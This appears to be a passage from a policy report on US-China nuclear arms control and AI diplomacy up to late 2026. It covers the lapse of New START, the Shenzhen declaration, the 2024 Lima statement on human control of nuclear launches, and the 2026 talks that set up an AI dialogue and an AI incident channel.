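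Yeaw's forecast of parity is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's numbers. The Pentagon expects China could have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which might still be only about a fifth of the American total. Yeaw may have been comparing only the warheads deployed on long-range missiles and bombers. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 of those. A Chinese arsenal growing past 1,000 could approach that figure in the early 2030s if China deployed most of its warheads in this way.

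Even without parity, the buildup means American planners have to consider a crisis with Russia and China at the same time, a problem they did not have during the Cold War. A force they thought sufficient against one may not be sufficient against both. China has said little to reassure them. In July 2026 it fired a missile into the Pacific, its third such test since the 1980s and its second in two years. Perry World House notes that China's reasons for expanding its forces remain uncertain.

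### The demand for three-way talks

Trump first proposed nuclear talks among the United States, Russia and China in 2019. New START was due to expire in February 2021, and his administration wanted to bring China into a broader agreement instead of just extending the treaty with Russia. In *Opportunities for Nuclear Arms Control Engagement With China* (2020), Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, saw no chance that Beijing would drop its refusal to join before the treaty expired. He was right. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration tried to start three-way talks in 2020, failed, and then refused a simple extension. The Biden administration extended the treaty for five years soon after taking office.

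Zhao did not think China's refusal served its long-term interests. China had benefited from American and Russian limits without accepting any itself, and he thought that could not last. His example was the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles. In the mid-2000s Russia complained that the treaty restricted its missiles while other countries, above all China, could build as many as they liked. Russia later deployed a missile that, according to Washington, violated the treaty, and the United States withdrew. China then faced the prospect of American missiles that the treaty had forbidden. Zhao argued that if Beijing had dealt with the Russian complaint, Moscow would have had one less reason to build the missile.

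Russia might well have built it anyway, given its other quarrels with the United States and NATO. But Zhao identified a weakness in China's position. A third country that stays outside a treaty gives both members a reason to leave, and it cannot control which member leaves first or what they build afterwards.

Moscow preferred talks among five countries because it wanted the British and French arsenals included as well. In February 2025 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told Reuters that the two sides were "going round in circles". Because of this dispute over the format, China seldom had to refuse a fully agreed invitation.

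### One meeting in Washington, 2023

The Biden administration had more modest aims and sought talks with China alone. On 6 November 2023, Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, met Sun Xiaobo, the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, in Washington. Their governments had agreed only to exchange views on arms control and reducing nuclear risks, and the two officials did not negotiate limits. China had never ruled out two-way talks about risks, and this format avoided comparing China with Russia.

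No second meeting followed, and in July 2024 China announced it was breaking off the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Even so, in November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Beijing's complaint about Taiwan was probably sincere. Einhorn had seen Chinese cooperation on exports suffer after large arms sales to the island in the 1990s. But the complaint also let China leave talks in which the Americans wanted more openness about its arsenal, and blame Washington for the break, without giving up anything it wanted. Chinese officials had hoped to gain satellite launches and American reactors from the export talks, whereas Stewart had no comparable reward to offer.

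Washington got only one meeting from the talks, but it gave up very little in return. The administration let the talks end rather than give up the option of arming Taiwan.

### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the American and Russian arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in decades. Vladimir Putin had proposed that both countries observe its central limits for another year while they negotiated a replacement. Trump did not take up the offer, and wrote on the day the treaty expired that experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". DiNanno said the next day that a new agreement would have to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address the "breakout growth" of China's stockpile. He did not say where such talks could take place or what China would gain from them.

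The main American argument against Putin's offer concerned China. Some politicians in Washington said another year of limits would make it harder for the United States to respond to the Chinese buildup, according to Gulf Today (2026). Perry World House lists the war in Ukraine and worry about China's growing arsenal among the main obstacles to preserving the treaty. China thus contributed to the collapse of a treaty it had never joined, much as Zhao had described in 2020.

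New START did restrict an option that some Americans wanted, the freedom to put more warheads on existing missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty, told a Senate committee two days before it expired that she would still accept the restriction for a time. Russia could add warheads quickly, and she thought the United States would be worse off if it had to respond to Russian and Chinese increases at the same time.

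Her argument seems stronger for the single year Putin had offered. The Pentagon expected the Chinese arsenal to grow over several years, and DiNanno said that the United States would expand its forces only "if directed by the President". Washington therefore gave up a check on Russia to gain the freedom to expand, which it had no announced plan to use immediately. The argument would be weaker for a long extension, because ten more years of limits set in 2010 might have left the United States poorly prepared for a much larger Chinese force. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in February that Moscow would hold its forces steady as long as Washington did. That is only a policy, and either government can drop it without notice.

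In May 2026 Xi and Putin met and criticised the United States for letting the treaty lapse, but Xi still did not offer to limit China's own forces.

### What Trump asked for in 2026

Trump has pressed the subject with Xi in person, and the two governments have described the results differently. After his visit to Beijing on 14 and 15 May, Trump told reporters that he had raised "denuclearization" and received "a very positive response". *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) notes that Foreign Minister Wang Yi did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement. Wang spoke of "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase the White House adopted in its fact sheet. Americans usually use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side has reason to strike first or start an arms race, but the Chinese phrase describes the whole relationship,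 including trade and politics.

Yeaw had said in April that the United States had given Russia and China "detailed proposals" for first steps on transparency, risk reduction and testing. Diplomats told *Arms Control Today* they could not confirm that a written proposal existed.

The same visit put one American option, selling arms to Taiwan, in doubt. Trump was holding back an arms package worth about $14 billion by one report and $12 billion by his own estimate. He told Fox News that his decision "depends on China" and called the package "a very good negotiating chip". He also discussed the sales with Xi, although Ronald Reagan had assured Taiwan's leaders in 1982 that Washington would not consult Beijing about them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said American policy on Taiwan had not changed.

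Officials rarely admit that they are withholding something because of talks with China, but here a president did so on television. He did not tie the package to nuclear weapons in particular, and he could still approve it. But the delay harms Taiwan whatever he decides later. In 2024, by contrast, the Biden administration let the nuclear talks lapse and continued the sales.

When Xi came to Washington on 24 September, the White House said Trump had "advocated for trilateral arms control negotiations". The Chinese account of the meeting again did not mention them.

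### Quiet meetings and the question of site visits

Lower-ranking officials have held more specific talks. During 2026 they met on the sidelines of the P5 process, an occasional dialogue among the five nuclear-weapon states that began in 2010. They discussed the size of China's forces and the alleged 2020 test, among other subjects. The five states met again in New York in the week of 5 October. None of the governments has published the results.

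On 6 October CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites. Its report, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026), presents the Trump administration as pushing for the visits. But according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), CNN's source said that China had raised the idea first, and that officials had talked about the US Energy Department's national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), a Chinese-language summary by the Russian state news agency, adds that the Americans were also willing to discuss visits to test sites. It says that Trump and Xi had not talked about the idea in September, and that China still firmly refused any discussion that might limit its buildup.

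Three days later senior Chinese officials told *Arms Control Today* that they had not proposed reciprocal visits. As the magazine reported it, their denial left open whether the subject had come up. Each side had a motive to attribute the proposal to the other. American officials could present a Chinese proposal as proof that pressure was working, while Chinese officials would not want to seem eager to open their laboratories after being publicly accused of cheating.

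The Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) nevertheless repeated the claim that China had proposed the visits. Its article, *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), stressed that the contacts were informal and preliminary, and treated the idea as a way of building trust, unrelated to American plans for three-way disarmament talks. It restated Beijing's view that such talks would be "unfair, unreasonable and infeasible". As an example of Chinese openness, it mentioned that in March China had taken diplomats from nearly 20 countries around the disused "816" nuclear plant in Chongqing.

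Visiting working sites would be much more useful than touring a disused one, though how useful would depend on what the visitors could see and measure. At a laboratory, scientists could meet and ask questions, but they would learn little about an event in the desert in 2020. Taking instruments to Lop Nur could help monitor future activity there, but would probably reveal less about the past, because some of the radioactive gases that inspectors look for after an underground explosion decay within weeks or months. Drilling might still find other traces, if China allowed it and anyone knew where to drill.

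Washington has taken other steps to improve the detection of nuclear tests. In May 2026 it joined Britain and France in proposing talks among the five recognized nuclear-weapon states on measures to monitor nuclear tests of any size. On 30 September it set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026).

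On 8 October, two days after the CNN report, Yeaw held a public event at the United Nations, where he repeated the charge against China and accused Russia of secret tests too. Several diplomats called his presentation "confrontational". The US mission, in announcing the event, dismissed the norm against testing as "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Yeaw did acknowledge that all five nuclear-weapon states had agreed in the 1990s that the treaty forbids even the smallest nuclear explosion.

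His complaint has some basis, because the monitoring network cannot reliably identify very small tests. But he accused China of breaking a rule while his own government's announcement cast doubt on whether the rule existed. According to Andreasen, China signed the treaty in the 1990s partly because it feared being isolated from the other nuclear powers, led by the United States. China now has less reason to fear isolation over a treaty that Washington opposes.

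### The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026

Trump got a three-way meeting with Xi and Putin on 19 November 2026. They met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, in southern China, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Their declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, and only the fourth concerns nuclear weapons. In its two sentences, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and say that their countries "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

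The first sentence repeats a formula that Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed in 1985. All five nuclear-weapon states had already repeated it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Putin has since threatened nuclear use more than once, so endorsing the formula evidently does little to constrain a leader.

The second sentence is new for these three countries at this level, but it commits them to very little. It sets no date, place or agenda. The declaration contains no limit, freeze, cut or promise to negotiate a treaty, and it does not mention nuclear testing, site visits or exchanges of information about forces. Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Wang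 Yi said that the three countries would stay in contact at working level. Trump rated the summit 12 on a scale of zero to 10 and said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

Kimball was less impressed, and in Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) he called the result "useful but woefully insufficient". He noted that the five powers' 2022 statement had gone further by naming a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal, and that the three governments could already discuss nuclear risks in the P5 process. As of his December article, the United States was not negotiating arms control with Russia or China. He wants the five to freeze the size of their forces while they talk. China would then have to accept the eight-to-one ratio at least for a time, and nothing Beijing has said suggests it would do so.

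Still, China gave some ground on format. It had rejected three-way talks on reducing arsenals since 2019, but it has now agreed to a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks. This narrower subject is easier for China to accept because a hotline or advance notice of a missile launch does not require it to reveal how many warheads it has. The same officials could in principle go on to discuss other matters, as the export talks of the 1990s moved from individual shipments to national regulations.

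In his own remarks, Xi called nuclear weapons a "Sword of Damocles" over humanity and said that they should in time be completely prohibited and destroyed, which is long-standing Chinese policy. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) observed that he did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins arms control talks. The omission is not enough to show a change in policy. China has not withdrawn the demand, and Xi, as host, had good reason to leave out an awkward condition if he wanted a friendly summit.

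Trump's account of the private conversations suggests that the condition survives in some form. On the morning of the summit he told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they say they will, and then ask whether he will cut 2,000 American weapons. Trump often reports other people's positions loosely, and Beijing has not confirmed the exchange. A cut of that size would shrink the American arsenal by up to 40 per cent and still leave it about five times as large as China's. If he repeated the offer correctly, it is more useful than a call for "drastic and substantive cuts", because it gives a number and would have China stop building in return.

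## The 2024 AI talks in Geneva and the statement on human control of nuclear weapons

China broke off its nuclear talks with Washington in July 2024, but four months later, in Lima, Peru, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden jointly stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement grew out of a separate effort to discuss artificial intelligence, which had started badly in Geneva that May. According to The Washington Times (2024), Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said in June that China was reluctant to discuss anything that might limit its arsenal but might be willing to talk about other nuclear issues, including AI.

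### How AI could lead to a nuclear launch

A nuclear-armed state needs sensors to detect an attack, staff to interpret the signals, leaders to decide what to do, and communications to carry their orders. AI could help at almost every step. Software can search satellite and radar data for signs of a launch, match weapons to targets and draw up possible responses. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add such tools to their conventional forces and nuclear command systems, because faster information could give them an advantage in a crisis.

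The simplest danger is a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. The Soviet Union built a system close to this, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, which can fire long-range missiles automatically if an attack kills or incapacitates the country's leaders. It is reportedly still in use.

A subtler danger is that a human gives the order based on a machine's mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A modern system might present the same error with more apparent evidence and leave the officer less time to doubt it. Kimball warns of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement, and notes that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

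AI could also make war more likely without being part of the command system. The Washington Times cited testimony to a congressional commission that AI could process enough sensor data to track mobile missiles and submarines. If Chinese leaders believed that American software could find the missiles they count on to strike back, they would have a reason to build more, or to fire sooner in a crisis. The same concern appears in Chinese military writings.

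### The unofficial dialogues

American and Chinese experts were discussing these dangers several years before their governments did. In October 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a "Track 2" dialogue, a series of talks among scholars and former officials who do not speak for their governments. The two institutions had held 11 rounds by January 2025, when participants described the dialogue in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

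Chris Meserole, who helped start it, said each team wrote memos early on about how AI systems can fail. He argued that if each country believed the other did not understand the risks, both would be tempted to skimp on safety and rush their systems into service. The teams also spent years on a glossary, published in August 2024. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said that when they discussed a term such as "meaningful human control", they wanted both to agree on a definition and to find out why the two sides understood it differently.

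They also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed many of them and wrote scenarios in which either country could have caused the accident. In some, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to stop an AI error in a conventional war from escalating. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist, recalled that nobody wanted to lose control and that almost everyone stressed keeping humans in the loop.

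Another unofficial group met in Thailand the same week as the Geneva talks. One exercise involved a weapon that killed a foreign pilot because of a faulty algorithm, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). The participants quickly saw that neither government would believe the other's claim that the death was an accident, and they began drafting standards for testing such weapons and investigating accidents. The conversations were sometimes rough. A former American official recalled that a Chinese participant, who may have been joking, proposed a "75% safety level" and, when the Americans objected, asked whether the cost was one dead American.

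Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team in the Brookings dialogue, said that the experts had agreed on human control of nuclear launches, among other points, and that the presidents later endorsed it. A participant in the Thailand meeting claimed that AI would probably not have reached the presidents' agenda in 2023 without such groups. People who spend years on unofficial talks have an obvious reason to think so. Fu Cong, then China's arms control chief, had also already proposed in January 2022 that the five nuclear-weapon states discuss AI, along with missile defence and outer space, according to The Japan Times (2022). The dialogues probably helped more by giving officials a vocabulary than by putting AI on the agenda.

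### What each government brought to Geneva

The United States had pledged in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for any use of nuclear weapons, and China had made no such pledge. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, suggested that the nuclear powers could adopt this commitment together. Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, that November and agreed to hold government talks on AI. But they did not set up formal discussions on AI in nuclear command and left that subject to Sullivan and Foreign Minister Wang Yi, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*.

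The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the senior technology official on the National Security Council staff, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American team. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team.

Washington wanted to rank the risks of military AI, compare methods of testing AI systems and get China to commit to human control of nuclear weapons. Beijing wanted to discuss American export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to the export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

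The official accounts are more polite but show the same split. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese readout, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, said China had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions and wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance. The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no agreement.

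### Why the meeting failed

Sullivan wrote in January 2026 that the meeting "didn't produce any significant results", though he thought it useful that the two sides had identified areas of risk that needed more work. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said the two sides had arrived with different ideas of the agenda.

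The published delegation lists complicate a common explanation, that Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) and *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) both describe this mismatch. The Chinese team included officials from the science and industry ministries and from the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services in China. The American team came from the White House and the State and Commerce Departments. MacCarthy and Schonander also say the meeting focused on military uses of AI, but neither list included a defence ministry.

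The more important difference was probably who led the Chinese team. A Chinese expert writing in Geopolitechs shortly after the meeting pointed out that Beijing had chosen its North America department over its arms control department, which handles negotiations on global AI governance. To him, this suggested that China saw the meeting mainly as part of its relationship with the United States and that AI safety was secondary. He called the meeting "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but thought a calm conversation was already a success given how tense relations were.

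He also described a disagreement that better preparation would not have resolved. American experts wanted to know whether China took the most extreme dangers seriously, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. Most Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI and the limits of American sanctions. Some thought China was already ahead on regulation, since its companies had to meet legal requirements on training data and safety assessments while the United States relied largely on voluntary promises.

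Chhabra gave a similar account from the American side six weeks after the meeting, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event*. He said the two countries did not overlap much in what they considered the main risks, and called the talks "an opening bid". He sometimes heard the message that "the West can afford to be worried about risk and safety" while others concentrated on putting AI to use.

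American participants disagree about whether the Chinese really believed that the danger of losing control of advanced AI was theoretical. Sullivan thinks Beijing was sincerely less worried about it, because China cared more about applying AI across its economy than about building a system that could match humans at every intellectual task. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the talks, doubts that China was so indifferent to such systems or so unaware of their risks. He says Chinese laboratories follow American research closely and fell behind because they lacked computing power, not by choice. If Remler is right, calling the danger theoretical was partly a way to turn the conversation to chips.

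Chhabra said that American technology controls were "not up for negotiation", and Washington also rejected trading chips for safety commitments. Beijing therefore got no relief on the issue it cared about most, and Washington remained free to tighten the controls. No second round took place under Biden, although the two governments agreed to hold one after Sullivan met Wang near Beijing in August, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation* (2024).

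### How Sullivan got the Lima statement

In June 2024, Chhabra said that human control of nuclear launches was "not agreed by China to date". The Washington Times reported that Beijing had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces during the Geneva talks, but in the transcript of his remarks, Chhabra did not say that China had refused in Geneva or explain why it had not agreed.

In September 2024, about 60 of the 100 countries at a conference on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding text calling for human control of "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China again did not sign on, as GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported.

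Two months later, on 16 November, Biden and Xi issued their statement in Lima. Sullivan writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that it took more than a year to negotiate, but in the PBS interview *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026) he said "nearly a year". Both roughly match the twelve months between the Woodside and Lima summits.

Sullivan gives two reasons for the delay. Chinese officials distrusted American proposals to reduce risk, and he told the Los Angeles Times that they tend to see any American offer to limit a capability as "a trap". Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China would have to publicly disagree with Moscow to agree with Washington.

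Sullivan has said less about why Beijing changed its mind. When reporters in Lima asked him, he told them to ask the Chinese, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he said. "We had this agreement today."

The Lima statement may have been easier for China to accept because it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Seoul text covered "all actions" concerning nuclear use, which could include the warnings and plans that come before a decision. Xi may also have preferred to make the pledge beside an American president instead of signing a text that dozens of other governments had drafted. Both explanations are guesses, but they fit the sequence of events better than the idea that, between September and November, China gave up a real plan to automate its launches.

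### What the statement covers

Renshaw and Hunnicutt's Reuters article, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, reported the two sentences the White House published on the subject. In the first, Biden and Xi endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the second, they stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it responsibly.

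Under the Lima text, either country could use AI to detect an attack, estimate its size, choose targets and recommend a response, as long as a human made the final decision. An officer in Petrov's position could receive a false warning from an AI system, and a president could act on the system's advice, and both would still be consistent with the text. Later descriptions often make the agreement sound more restrictive than it was. The Los Angeles Times, for example, wrote incorrectly that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

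The statement also places almost no limits on conventional weapons. Its second sentence calls for care in general terms but does not rule out any particular weapon. Yet an autonomous weapon that struck a missile base or radar station by mistake might start a crisis in which leaders had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

The statement also provides no way to verify compliance. It does not define human control, so a leader who spent an hour weighing the evidence and an officer who approved a computer's recommendation in ten seconds could both meet the standard. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would find it much harder to establish what software does inside a secret command system. Sullivan himself lists verification among the main ways in which AI is harder to manage than nuclear arms. Lu Chuanying cited past agreements on conduct in cyberspace as a warning. Governments could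 not verify one another's behaviour, he said, so they ended up accusing one another of breaking the rules.

### Did the pledge cost anything?

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither country gave anything up. Each thought it wise, for its own reasons, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. They say the governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, not whether to follow it.

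This is plainly true of the United States, which had made its own pledge in 2022. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* noted that a US national security memorandum in October 2024 explicitly prohibited handing the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI. The Lima statement therefore ruled out only military options that the United States had already renounced. The statement wasn't a treaty, and a later president could drop the policy without breaking the law.

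The argument is less certain for China, because outsiders do not know how it uses AI in its nuclear command system, but it is probably still right. A ruling party that guards its control of the army has little reason to let software start a nuclear war. Before Woodside, Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, predicted that any deal would be "low-hanging fruit" and said that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" on this one, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023).

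Sullivan replies that nothing is low-hanging fruit with the Chinese government. The year of negotiation and the refusal to sign in Seoul partly support him. They suggest that Beijing saw a disadvantage in making the promise publicly with the United States, but they do not show that keeping it required a sacrifice. Both views can therefore be right. China probably gave up no weapon or plan it wanted, but it did give up some of its solidarity with Russia and its habit of rejecting American proposals on nuclear risk.

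Whether the statement was worth a year's work depends on what it can be used for. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI while competing hard. He was defending his own achievement, but he acknowledged to reporters in Lima that nobody was about to give a machine control of nuclear weapons. He was worried about the longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field.

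Diplomats can also cite a public promise later, as American officials did in 1998 with China's pledge on Iran. But they could do so only because intelligence had revealed a planned sale. A change in the software of a Chinese command centre would be far harder to detect, so the Lima statement is less useful for holding Beijing to account than the export pledges were.

The statement's value therefore depends largely on whether the two governments build on it, and at first they did not. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue but found them uninterested. The administration returned to the subject only in the spring of 2026, and a joint pledge about military decisions followed that November.

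### Building on the statement

Some specialists think AI in nuclear command is the most promising subject for the next agreement. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, launched a project on the subject in November 2026 with a paper arguing that there may be more room for cooperation here than elsewhere in AI or nuclear policy. Traditional arms control talks have stalled, but concern about AI has already led to modest progress on nuclear risk outside them. Governments have also found it fairly easy to disavow letting a machine launch nuclear weapons on its own, although they have yet to make formal commitments.

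The Lima statement supports this argument. The two presidents agreed on it only months after China had left the nuclear talks, and it did not require either country to reveal or limit its forces. It is therefore weak evidence of how China would respond to a proposal that did.

The paper also answers two common objections. The first is that AI changes too quickly for any agreement to keep up. Perry World House replies that an agreement would not be obsolete within months, because what matters is how fast armed forces can absorb a new tool, and fitting one into their training, doctrine and routines takes years. The second objection is that private companies, not governments, develop most of the technology. The paper treats this as an advantage because some commercial standards and testing methods are already public, so governments could refer to them in an agreement without opening up a classified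 programme.

The reply about speed is persuasive for nuclear command, where a mistake could be catastrophic and officers have good reason to be cautious. It may be less persuasive in a crisis or an arms race, when a government that fears falling behind might deploy a new system early. Public standards would help the two countries agree on what counts as a good test, but neither could be sure that the other had run the test on the software it uses.

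Kimball wants the nuclear powers to go much further. He proposes a formal, ideally binding commitment to human control, and technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop an AI system from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. Military officials would report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check that they followed good practice.

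A formal commitment would be the easiest of these for Beijing, since Xi has already endorsed the principle. In November 2025 China also published an arms control white paper that, for the first time, gave a chapter to outer space, cyberspace and AI. *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, 2026) takes this as a sign that Beijing will be more active on these subjects. Audits would be the hardest, because China's command system is at least as sensitive as the warhead counts it already resists. Talks on firebreaks might fall in between, because engineers could discuss how such a barrier should work without saying where their own country had installed one.

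## The 2026 summits: an AI dialogue, an incident channel and a pledge on military decisions

The Trump administration took up AI with Beijing in the spring of 2026, after an American company built a model that worried both governments. By late November Trump and Xi had met three times. Their governments had opened a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a line for warnings about AI incidents. According to the American account, the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

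### What changed after 2024

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, a leading American AI company, announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws, and that the company would not release the model to the public. Anyone who finds such a flaw can repair it or use it to break in, so Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to help selected organisations strengthen their systems against attacks that Mythos had made possible. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point in the effort to restart the talks. By July the project covered 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

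OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do similar work. Just before the May summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that both models had found flaws that experts had missed for decades.

Chinese officials, who in Geneva had treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical danger, were also sceptical about Mythos at first. According to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, they suspected American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Later, she says, they began to worry that American firms would develop powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecoms networks and infrastructure exposed. Lee is inferring Beijing's motives from outside, but self-interest is a more plausible motive than a sudden commitment to AI safety.

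China had also begun preparing for extreme risks before Mythos. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the counterpart of the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). That year's national emergency plan put AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Xi has called for systems to monitor technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, and has singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh take these as signs that the two governments now see the risks in more similar ways. China's planning for AI emergencies at home also makes warnings from abroad more useful to it.

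### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI when Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, speaking four days after the visit, said the two leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

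Bessent's goal is hard to reach without discussing open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Almost all Chinese models are open, and the Trump administration encourages American companies to publish open models too. Terrorists and criminals do not need to steal a model that its developer has put online. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers showed in June that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments to work on making open models more secure. They oppose pressing China to restrict them, because they think Beijing would see that as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry. They are probably right about Beijing's reaction, but their approach would still let terrorists and criminals get a powerful model the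 easiest way, by downloading it.

Bessent expected discussions on the protocol to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to start. By late July, officials were planning to meet in September, shortly before Xi's visit to the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

Meanwhile, Washington was changing its own rules. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access, and Anthropic withdrew the model altogether. The government soon lifted the controls on Fable but limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander call the episode a setback for stable American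 policy on AI. The episode also gave Chinese officials reason to wonder how long any American position would last.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

The first session took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a round of trade talks in which Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by China's official news agency, Xinhua, covers AI in a single sentence at the end. Four days later, the Chinese Commerce Ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

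At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the Foreign Ministry had led the Chinese team, and White House and State Department officials had led the American one. The trade negotiators meet more often, which CGAIG, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, saw as a practical reason to give them the subject of AI. He Lifeng also outranks the official who led the Chinese team in Geneva. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt talks on AI safety.

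Although CGAIG expected the new arrangement to pull the dialogue towards export controls, the New York talks left out controls on chip exports, which had taken over the Geneva meeting (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent instead proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Associated Press, 2026, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*). Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

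At the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House published its account late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published its own on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the relevant passages from both, which match closely. Both governments announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and an agreement "to establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They differed slightly on when the next exchange would happen. The White House said "by" November, and China said "in" November.

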